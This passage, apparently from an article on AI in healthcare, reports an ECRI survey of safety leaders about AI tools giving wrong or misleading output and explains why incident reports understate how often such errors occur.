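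ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small and informal to estimate how often AI tools fail. But if a third of the people responsible for safety can't say whether they have seen an AI error, many errors probably go unreported.

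Incident reports can reveal failures that no chart tracks, and one serious report can be enough to pause a tool. Hospitals can't calculate an error rate from these reports, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported or, in most cases, how often staff used the tool. TechTarget cites data from the US Office of Inspector General showing that about half of all patient safety events go unreported. A month without reports is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe, and a hospital should not restart a paused tool for that reason alone.
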